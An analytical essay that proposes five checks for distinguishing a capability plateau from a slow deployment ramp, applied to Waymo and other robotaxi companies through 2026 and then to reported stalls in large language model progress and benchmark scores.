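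Developers are more hopeful, though they share some of his worries. In *Driving The Long Tail*, written for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that training bigger models on more data would alone be hopelessly slow. They estimate that cutting a model's error from one in 100 to one in a million this way could take 10^40 times as much data and as many parameters (the model's adjustable numbers).

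Their remedy is an AI tool called Meteor that looks for the pattern behind a failure. In one example, its hypothesis was that the software had trouble recognizing people whose legs or heads were hidden. It searched Mobileye's recordings for similar cases, such as feet hidden behind a car hood, checked that the software failed on those too, and then used them for training. It can also generate video when real examples run out. If this works, each failure leads to fixes for a whole family of similar failures, which Koopman's example leaves out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua gave no figures for how much Meteor had reduced failures, and Mobileye has an obvious interest in the tool's success.

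The services that have opened since 2020 use remote staff to get around part of the problem. A car does not have to handle every strange situation if it can recognize one, stop safely and ask the staff for help. If it does this in 99 of every 100 situations it cannot handle, it cuts its dangerous failures a hundredfold, equivalent to halving them 6.6 times, without learning to handle any of those situations.

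Koopman agrees that remote staff make today's robotaxis workable. But he still worries that a confused car may not call them, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The long tail of rare situations did not prevent Waymo's launch, but it probably slows the expansion. Waymo's recurring trouble with freeway construction zones is the kind of problem Koopman predicted.

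### When the halvings take longer

Improvement also need not be exponential. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, studied how large software systems become more reliable as people test them and fix the bugs. Testers find the common bugs first, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find. Under quite general assumptions, the failure rate after *t* tests is about *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant. This matches the findings of an earlier study of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems.

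If each halving of the failure rate takes twice as much testing as the one before, a company that drove the same number of test miles every year would halve its rate between the first and second years, again by the fourth, and again by the eighth. Its progress would look like a plateau even to its own engineers, although it had not hit any limit.

But testing has not stayed constant. Google's cars had driven 1.4 million miles by early 2016, and Waymo had reached about 20 million by early 2020, which is close to a doubling every year. If each doubling of total testing halves failures, then failures halve about every year, as in the model. This exponential decline can continue as long as the company keeps expanding its testing exponentially, which is expensive.

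Brady and colleagues showed that *k*/*t* is often the best that testing can achieve, and many products do worse. According to *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, failure rates in industry are typically inversely proportional to testing time raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows what this would mean for the company in the model, which needs a thousandfold improvement.

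| Failure rate falls as total testing to the power of | Increase in total testing needed | Years needed if total testing doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10 |
| 0.6 | 100,000 times | 17 |
| 0.3 | 10 billion times | 33 |

At the slowest rate of improvement in the industrial range, the pessimists' "decades" would have been about right for the first launch. Waymo launched sooner, in 2020, eleven years after Google's project began, though its starting failure rate and threshold differed from the round numbers used here.

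Besides road miles, a company can increase the computing power it uses to train its driving models. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of doing so at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained models of different sizes on recordings of Waymo's safety drivers, then had the models drive in 30-second simulated scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the simulated car caused a collision or traveled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as a power of the computing used in training, so here too, each halving took a larger increase than the last.

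The curve that fitted their results also included a constant, a number of failures that more computing would not remove. A similar constant appeared in how well the models predicted the movements of other road users. Baniodeh and colleagues could not say whether this second constant was a real limit or came from the experiment, for instance from limited data or from giving the models only a simplified description of the scene. The failures were also simulated and included driving too slowly, so they differ greatly from crashes on real roads, and the constant doesn't show where a real car would stop improving, or whether it would.

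## How to tell a capability plateau from a slow deployment ramp

In a capability plateau, a system stops getting better at its task under unchanged conditions. In a deployment ramp, a system that works spreads slowly because money, vehicles, permits or demand are limited, or because of caution. The two can look alike for years to people outside the company. Five checks help to tell them apart.

### Five checks

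The most direct check is the failure rate under unchanged conditions, meaning the same streets, hours, weather and definition of a failure. On a plateau the rate stays level for years while the company is still working on the software, whereas on a ramp it keeps falling or is already low enough for the service to run. Companies seldom keep conditions the same, though, so the average rate can mislead. Suppose a fleet fails once every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 4,000 miles downtown, and does a tenth of its driving downtown. Its average is one failure every 14,300 miles. Then the software becomes twice as reliable in both places, which gives the company the confidence to do 60 percent of its driving downtown. The fleet now fails once every 11,800 miles, which looks like a decline.

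The range of conditions the cars can handle is easier to see from outside. A company on a plateau keeps to the same few districts or withdraws from some of them, while a company on a ramp adds night driving, rain, freeways and new cities, and usually needs less time for each addition. But a company may also stay small for business reasons, and a larger area is not always more varied, since a tenth dry suburb adds square miles but little difficulty.

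Human help per mile includes interventions by safety drivers in testing and advice from remote staff in service. If the cars need as much help per mile as they did years earlier, the software has probably stalled, and staff costs will grow as fast as the fleet. If the need keeps falling, each worker can look after more cars. But the count also depends on how the company has set up the cars. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars asked staff to confirm decisions that the software could mostly make alone, and Waymo could reduce those requests by changing its rules. The count also misses cases where a car should have asked for help and did not.

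Removing safety drivers is a strong sign of a ramp because the company stakes its reputation on it. During a ramp, the company removes them in one place and then in others, whereas on a plateau they stay year after year or come back. But a company under pressure may remove them too early. It can also move employees out of the car without removing them from the operation. Brooks complained in mid-2026 that some of Tesla's supposedly driverless taxis had a human following in a chase car.

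Finally, a slow ramp should speed up with more money, vehicles or permits. If a company has working software but too few cars, more cars should soon produce more rides. If the software is the problem, more money will pay for more test cars and safety drivers, but driverless rides will stay rare. A rich company can hide weak demand for a while by paying for growth at a loss. A regulator may also refuse a permit because the software is not good enough, so an apparent shortage of permits can really be a lack of capability.

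Only the failure rate measures a plateau directly. The other four are ways to infer one when there is no trustworthy failure rate, as has usually been the case.

### California's disengagement figures

Claims Journal (2020) noted that for years the only standardized measure of the technology that the American public could see was California's count of disengagements, the moments in testing when the safety driver has to take over. The table gives Waymo's results for eight of the reporting years from 2016 to 2025, each of which runs from December to November.

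| Year | Miles per disengagement | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 5,100 | The best result of any company |
| 2017 | About 5,600 | Waymo nearly halved its California testing and did more in other states |
| 2018 | 11,017 | The rate halved in a year |
| 2019 | 13,219 | Cruise was close behind at 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | Only 21 disengagements |
| 2021 | About 7,900 | Waymo introduced a new vehicle |
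| 2023 | 17,311 | A quarter of Waymo's test miles had no safety driver |
| 2025 | 19,234 | The count left out Waymo's public service |

The 2016 figure comes from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the 2017 figure from 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* and the 2018 figure from Waymo (2019). Claims Journal (2018) reported the cut in California testing. The 2020 figure comes from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and the details for 2021 come from a Verge article copied on the site techyes. The last two figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

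Waymo's distance between disengagements grew by 45 percent from 2019 to 2025, a pace that would double it in about 11 years. Anyone who compared only the distances for those two years would have concluded that Waymo had almost stopped improving. Over the same period, though, it went from about 1,500 paying users near Phoenix, most of them riding with a safety driver, to 15 million driverless rides in a year.

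The mismatch arises mainly because the disengagement figures leave out cars that operate under a deployment permit. Companies do not have to report disengagements for those cars, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Once Waymo trusts its software in a place, its driving there tends to drop out of the figures, and the driving that remains is more likely to involve new vehicles, software and streets. In 2021, for example, when Waymo had just opened its driverless service in Arizona, its California rate became almost four times worse, which it attributed to bringing in a new vehicle.

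The companies also decide which disengagements to count. The Robot Report explained that a company may simulate what the car would have done if the safety driver had not stepped in, and leave out the disengagement if the car would have handled the situation. Most disengagements are probably harmless. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* cites simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five of the situations where safety drivers took over would otherwise have ended in a collision. Safety drivers differ in how readily they take over, and Chris Urmson warned in 2020 that judging companies by their disengagement figures would put pressure on safety drivers not to take over.

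Disengagement rates are even less reliable when the counts are small. With only 21 disengagements, Waymo's true rate in 2020 could have been anywhere from one every 20,000 miles to one every 48,000. Zoox had the best figure of any company in 2023, 177,602 miles per disengagement, but it had only four disengagements. In 2025 it had 20 and averaged 60,682 miles. Cruise reported no disengagements in 2023, the year California suspended its permits.

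Companies had complained about the measure for years. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomy, told Claims Journal in 2020 that some of the objections were valid but others "come across as disingenuous". Regulations that the California DMV was still finalizing in February 2026 would replace the count with measures that leave less to judgment. These include the number of times a test car brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, and the number of cars that get stuck during driverless testing.

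### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Crashes are a better measure because they include the public service and don't require guessing what would have happened if a safety driver had done nothing. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the most recent peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and human driving in the same areas. It takes the human crash rate from police reports and state estimates of miles driven, and sorts crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 79 percent fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Among the results by type, Human Progress lists 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians.

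Waymo has continued the comparison on its website, using the same methods. Waymo gives these results for 271.3 million miles through June 2026, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car (or the human's car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
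| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The top line comes from about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo's researchers produced all of those figures, so an outside study matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used the crash reports that operators of self-driving cars must file with NHTSA. Because companies had to report even trivial contact until 2025, Teoh and colleagues read the account of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the rate of 4.06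 for human drivers in the same places and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

Critics object that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the bar Waymo had passed "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating them does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the cars people drive could also explain part of the gap between Waymo's crash rate and theirs. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that tested this. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers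 of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap.

The choice of human crash rate matters more. In San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had only 35 percent fewer crashes overall than human drivers, which Streetsblog USA thought might reflect inconsistent police reporting. For injury crashes, the study used a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's website uses 6.71. Waymo raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5 to allow for unreported injuries, and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time. Those adjustments are reasonable, but an outsider cannot easily check how much of the fivefold difference they explain. Waymo had 76 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the IIHS figures and 90 percent fewer on its own.

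Another objection to the injury results is that an empty car has fewer people to injure. About half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28 percent of the more severe crashes of all companies' driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. This weakens the injury results but doesn't overturn them, because even if Waymo's injury rate in the IIHS study were twice as high, it would still be about 60 percent below the human rate.

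Companies also write the crash accounts that researchers depend on. Jang had an AI model sort the accounts and checked the results against the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes the contact points showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way, because it tended to follow the company's description. Human readers may also be swayed by the company's description, though less than the model was.

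All of these studies leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objections that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are too rare to say much about. The IIHS study contained no fatal Waymo crash, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles. The results also do not cover companies that do not publish their mileage.

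For judging a plateau, the trend in crashes matters more than the comparison with human drivers. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's crash rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, but with 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, that could well be chance. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers barely changed, from 79 percent at 56.7 million miles to 82 percent at 271.3 million. This doesn't necessarily show a plateau in capability, because most of the remaining crashes are ones in which somebody else hits the car. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the main cause in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Even a perfect driver would still get hit at red lights, so Waymo's crash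 rate could level off while its software kept improving.

Changes in reporting rules can also create a trend in the data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated that incidents for all US self-driving cars fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles driven more than tripled. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report many of the most minor crashes, which probably explains part of the fall.

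### A test with the conditions held still

A 2025 Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues comes closest to measuring failures under unchanged conditions. They trained 84 driving models, the largest about 130 times the size of the smallest, on up to 447,000 hours of recorded driving, or 5.6 million miles. Every model drove in the same simulated scenes, and the models differed mainly in the amount of computing used to train them.

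A model can avoid collisions by hardly moving, so the researchers adjusted the models until all were about equally assertive. Bigger models still failed less often. This matters because earlier studies had often found that models that predicted recorded traffic well did not drive well in simulation.

The study also suggests that the best use of ten times as much computing is to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same amount of computing, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because a driving model needs more data to learn the rarer situations. A company's progress could therefore slow because it runs short of useful driving recordings before it runs short of computing. However, smaller models are easier to run on a car's computer.

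The results are evidence against a plateau in 2025 for the models Waymo tested, but they cover only a little over a hundredfold range of computing. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that establishing a law of this kind for their distance measures would take a much wider range. The possible floor in their curves also remains unexplained. The public would learn more if Waymo reran the same scenes every year and published the number of failures.

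### What was visible in early 2020

*Driverless Cars Stall*, a review of 2019, argued that engineers did not yet know how to handle rare events. This was a real argument for a plateau, but the review did not cite a failure rate. It also reported that Waymo had closed its research site in Austin and that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, thought autonomous vehicles would probably never drive in all conditions. Krafcik's remark, however, was about a car that can drive anywhere. The review also mentioned that sensors were expensive, which is a reason for a slow ramp, and that Cruise and Tesla had postponed their taxis, which showed that the companies had promised too much.

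The five checks would have given a different picture in February 2020, just before the pandemic stopped testing.

| Check | What a reader could find out | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Waymo's disengagement rate fell 50 percent in 2018 and 17 percent in 2019 | Still improving, perhaps more slowly |
| Range of conditions | A small service near Phoenix, and a closed site in Austin | A plateau, or a decision to concentrate |
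| Human help per mile | Nothing about remote staff | Nothing |
| Safety drivers | Waymo's cars "usually" had one, according to Claims Journal | The start of a ramp |
| Response to money, vehicles and permits | Waymo was still limiting who could ride | Nothing |

The smaller improvement in 2019 was the best numerical evidence for a plateau, but it was weak because the routes and software had changed. The figure more than doubled in 2020 and collapsed in 2021. The word "usually" was more informative, because it meant that Waymo was already carrying passengers in some cars with nobody ready to take over.

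A careful reader could have concluded that Waymo, the leading company, was probably reliable enough for a few driverless rides in one easy place. A sensible forecast would have been about even odds of a small public driverless service by the end of 2021. The evidence did not support putting the first service decades away. It also gave no reason to expect driverless taxis in Boston or Chicago soon, because Waymo had not shown that its cars could handle harder places without a safety driver.

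Waymo had better evidence but did not publish it until late 2020, after the service had opened to the public. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes every contact its cars had over 6.1 million miles in the area where they would run without drivers, and simulates what would have happened after each disengagement if the safety driver had not stepped in. This was close to the failure rate that outsiders needed.

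### Companies that failed

Several well-funded companies did fail. A company's failure is evidence about the whole field only if the same cause would stop its rivals too.

In 2018, Uber's self-driving cars could not average even 13 miles between human interventions. A fatal crash and financial losses ended the program, but Waymo's cars were already going hundreds of times farther without help, so the stall was specific to Uber.

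Starsky is harder to judge. At the end of 2019, *Driverless Cars Stall* still listed it among the companies working on driverless trucks, but it closed within months. Its founder described steeply rising costs for each improvement, which is close to a plateau, and other companies might have reached the same one. But Starsky was a small start-up, and a richer company could have kept paying. Its closure showed that its funding was not enough for driverless trucks at the time.

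Argo, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, began driving without safety drivers in Miami and Austin a few months before it closed in October 2022. It had passed one of the more demanding checks, but its owners no longer wanted to fund the next stage, and Ford shifted to driver aids that it could sell sooner. Argo lost its funding while its technology was still advancing, although the owners' judgment that profits were far off was partly a judgment about the technology.

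Cruise is the most instructive failure because it looked successful on several checks. Its disengagement figures were close to Waymo's in 2019 and 2020. In the 2023 reporting year it had California's largest test fleet, 510 cars, and drove 2.1 million test miles with no safety driver, more than any other company. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and California suspended its permits that month. Brooks writes that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems, including that crash. General Motors closed the service for good in December 2024.

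A reader in the summer of 2023 could have noticed some warning signs about Cruise. The company later admitted that its remote staff were stepping in a few percent of the time. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to involve the police, against 18 percent of Waymo's, and thought Cruise's cars slightly more likely to be the main cause. Outsiders could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because it did not publish all its miles. It had removed its safety drivers and expanded quickly, but neither step proved that its software was reliable enough.

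Driverless passenger services in California kept growing after Cruise, the company with the largest fleet, stopped operating, which suggests that the field as a whole had not stalled. CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, reported that these services averaged under 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022. They drove more than a million miles from September to November 2023, the quarter in which Cruise stopped, and over two million in one quarter of 2024, even without Cruise.

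Falling test mileage can suggest an industry in retreat even as driverless service grows. In California, test mileage fell from more than 9 million miles in 2023 to just over 4 million in 2024, and nine companies stopped testing, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*. Cities of the Future's *Waymo and Zoox Lead the Way in AV Testing* explains that leading companies were moving from supervised testing to driverless testing and taxi service, though Cruise's exit also cut the total. The industry's leading service grew fastest in California that same year.

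### California's rides in 2026

The ride figures that Waymo reports to CPUC make a good live case. Its growth in the state slowed in the first quarter of 2026, and then rides fell. Hubbard gives these weekly averages:

| 2026 | Rides per week in California | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | 330,400 | The peak until September |
| June | About 315,000 | Waymo had stopped using freeways on May 19 |
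| July and August | About 288,000 | Freeway rides began to return at the end of July |
| September | About 357,000 | Record |

Hubbard had already asked in a newsletter that spring whether Waymo's growth in California was flattening. After the decline in May and June, Hubbard suggested that the freeway pause might be responsible, and planned to check whether rides rebounded and the average trip got longer again in the next release of data. Rides did rebound, and in September they were 50 percent higher than a year earlier. The average trip rose from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third.

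The result is weaker than it looks. The average trip was longer in the third quarter than in May, before the pause had most of its effect, even though freeways were available for only part of the quarter. Something else must have lengthened trips, perhaps new territory or airport rides. Rides also stayed low through August, after freeways had begun to reopen, and September's rides were only 8 percent above April's.

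Adding cars did not increase Waymo's ridership over the summer. Its fleet kept growing, and its cars drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second, but they gave 3 percent fewer rides. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half. Waymo was therefore short of passengers, or of trips that its cars could make quickly enough without freeways, rather than short of cars. Rides jumped 24 percent in September, which suggests that it had not run out of willing customers. In mid-August the CPUC approved an expansion from five counties to 18, but Waymo said the rollout would be gradual, so the permit can explain only part of the jump.

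There was no sign of a plateau on city streets. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, down from 291, although its cars drove farther. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which CPUC has published comparable figures. CPUC counts any contact as a collision, however slight. Fewer rides and more empty miles might have lowered the rate, but collisions per ride also fell, by 29 percent. Remote help per mile stayed flat, and two quarters are too few to tell whether progress there has stalled.

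On freeways, by contrast, a software failure reduced the number of rides. Waymo stopped using freeways because its cars had driven into construction zones. The drop in rides alone might have suggested that Californians were losing interest, and the safety recall alone might have suggested that Waymo had reached the limit of its technology. The better reading is that the software was good enough for city streets but not for freeway construction zones. Forecasters therefore have to apply the five checks to each kind of driving separately.

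It is too early to call the freeway problem a plateau. Waymo worked on it for about ten weeks, returned to freeways, and failed again in early November in much the same way. One failed fix shows that the problem is hard. If Waymo returns several more times and keeps failing in construction zones, the case for a plateau on freeways will be strong, even if its city service is still expanding.

The November ban offers a cleaner test of what caused the summer dip. If the loss of freeways was the main reason, California rides should fall again from mid-November, by roughly the 13 percent they fell from April to July and August. Waymo's suspension of service in San Francisco during the storms later that month will make the result harder to interpret. If rides hold steady despite the ban and the suspension, something other than freeways probably caused most of the dip.

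## What the driverless case says about apparent stalls in AI

Commentators have reported several times since 2022 that AI was stalling, much as they did with driverless cars in 2019. These reports drew the most attention in March 2022, November 2024 and August 2025. All of them concerned large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write text or computer code.

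The five checks for driverless cars must be adapted to such models. The failure rate under unchanged conditions becomes the share of questions that successive models miss on the same test, run the same way. The range of conditions becomes the kinds and lengths of task the models can do. Human help per mile becomes the time people spend correcting the output, and removing the safety driver becomes using output that nobody has checked. The effect of more money is hard for outsiders to judge because companies spend on several methods at once.

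### March 2022: "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Gary Marcus, a scientist who had sold a machine-learning company to Uber, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that deep learning might be approaching diminishing returns. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on examples, and both chatbots and driverless cars rely on it. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models improved predictably with more data. Marcus replied that such "scaling laws" were only observed trends and might end, as the long improvement in computer chips had begun to end.

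Marcus cited tests of models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, which showed that size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper, which found that bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. When Marcus and a colleague asked GPT-3 to continue a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drinks it and dies. Marcus also cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a program built on explicit rules beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

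This was better evidence than most of the driverless pessimists had offered, because the researchers had kept the tests the same and varied the size of the model, which is close to the first check. But they had tested only one way of improving the models, making them larger, and companies could also change their training methods.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out that GPT-4 was a significant advance and came only about a year after the essay. Marcus replied in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that progress in some directions is not progress in all, and that he would raise the same concerns again.

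The essay is hard to score because it can be read as making two different claims. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Nobody can test that claim cleanly, because companies have since changed much more than the size of their models. The other claim, that progress was close to a wall, has done badly, including on new situations, which Marcus considered the great weakness of deep learning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy game that changes with every run, to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

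Marcus applied his argument to driverless cars too, warning that tens of billions of dollars might be wasted if scaling did not make them safe. Waymo's 2025 simulations suggest that scaling helps, although the company also relies on maps and remote staff. Marcus's example of a rare situation has held up better. A Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode had failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, and Philip Koopman was still using a hand-held stop sign as a hard case in 2026.

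### November 2024: smaller gains from bigger training runs

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had leveled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous amount of text.

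These reports were based on how much a model gained from extra computing in one stage of its training. They came largely from insiders describing unpublished results, so outsiders could not check them, just as they could not see Waymo's best safety data in early 2020. The reports may well have been accurate, but the scaling laws also predict smaller gains. As in Waymo's simulations, each extra billion dollars buys less improvement than the one before, even when the trend holds.

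Companies then improved the models in other ways. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which it had trained to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). The best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely difficult mathematics problems, jumped from 2 percent to 24 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* It reached 40.7 percent by the end of 2025.

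Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in March 2025 that four sources of AI progress would keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, computing used while the model answers, and software that lets a model act as an agent. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he says he thinks that so far they have. Someone watching only pre-training in late 2024 would have seen a slowdown just as overall progress was speeding up. California's disengagement figures misled people about Waymo in a similar way.

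Many experts were also pessimistic that winter. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

### August 2025: the reception of GPT-5

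OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and The New Yorker published an article on what would happen if AI did not get much better. The complaints rested mostly on people's impressions of the model after years of expectation. Some were about OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, an older model whose manner many people preferred, rather than about GPT-5's ability. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

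People were also comparing GPT-5 with models only a few months old, such as o3, whereas almost three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. Suppose errors halve every year. A company that releases one model a year cuts errors by 50 percent with each release, while a company that releases four a year cuts them by only about 16 percent. The second company's new models will look less impressive even though it is improving just as fast.

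That same month, Todd made formal forecasts as part of a forecasting panel. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94 percent. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent a year before that.

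The table also includes results from two tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out an unstated rule. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions.

| Test | Earlier score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (before o3, late 2024) | 94% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
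| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) and 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), both November 2026 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's. The Fable score on ARC-AGI-3 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize ran it in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so changing the setup raised the same model's score by about 30 points. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the previous version, gave that model's score as 99.9 percent. A reader who compared that with the 70.3 percent for its successor could wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models were getting worse.

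### Why a steady gain can look flat

Todd blamed some of his errors on misreading test scores. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, and much larger than going from 10 to 12 percent.

The reason is easier to see in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose that a series of models starts at 1 percent and that each model doubles the odds of the one before:

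| Doublings | Score | Points gained since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 4 | 14% | 13 |
| 8 | 72% | 58 |
| 12 | 98% | 26 |

The models improve at the same pace throughout, but their scores barely move at first, then rise quickly, then flatten near the top. Someone who looked only at the early scores or only at the late ones might report a stall. FrontierMath went through about five doublings between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about four and a half more by September 2026. The second period was slightly faster, but the comparison is rough because companies also changed their testing methods.

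Epoch AI, a research group, tries to avoid the problem by merging many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, a period that includes the reports about pre-training and the disappointment over GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

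However, the index doesn't show differences between kinds of task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed an older Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, at programming. Epoch AI's scores for past models also change slightly. Lee reported a score of 164 for Fable 5.1, but by late October Mantell and Stewart reported 166, so readers should compare scores published on the same day.

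### How the forecasters did

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18.

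Driverless-car executives did far worse, since every prediction on Rodney Brooks's list that had come due was wrong. Anyone who had learned from driverless cars to ignore executives would have been misled about AI in 2025. But Todd chose which forecasts to look at and had argued publicly for fast progress, so others might score the same period somewhat less harshly.

Forecasters did not always underestimate AI, either. In Epoch AI's review of a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the actual result was 72.6 percent. The largest miss was 20 points, on a cybersecurity test. One participant who later reviewed their own answers had been too optimistic about nearly every test and much too pessimistic about revenue. The reports of a stall apparently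 did not mislead these forecasters, and the large errors Todd describes concern 2026 more than 2025.

Forecasters were better at predicting the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none.

### The work that still fails

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research, and grades them by the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for changes if a person had submitted it.

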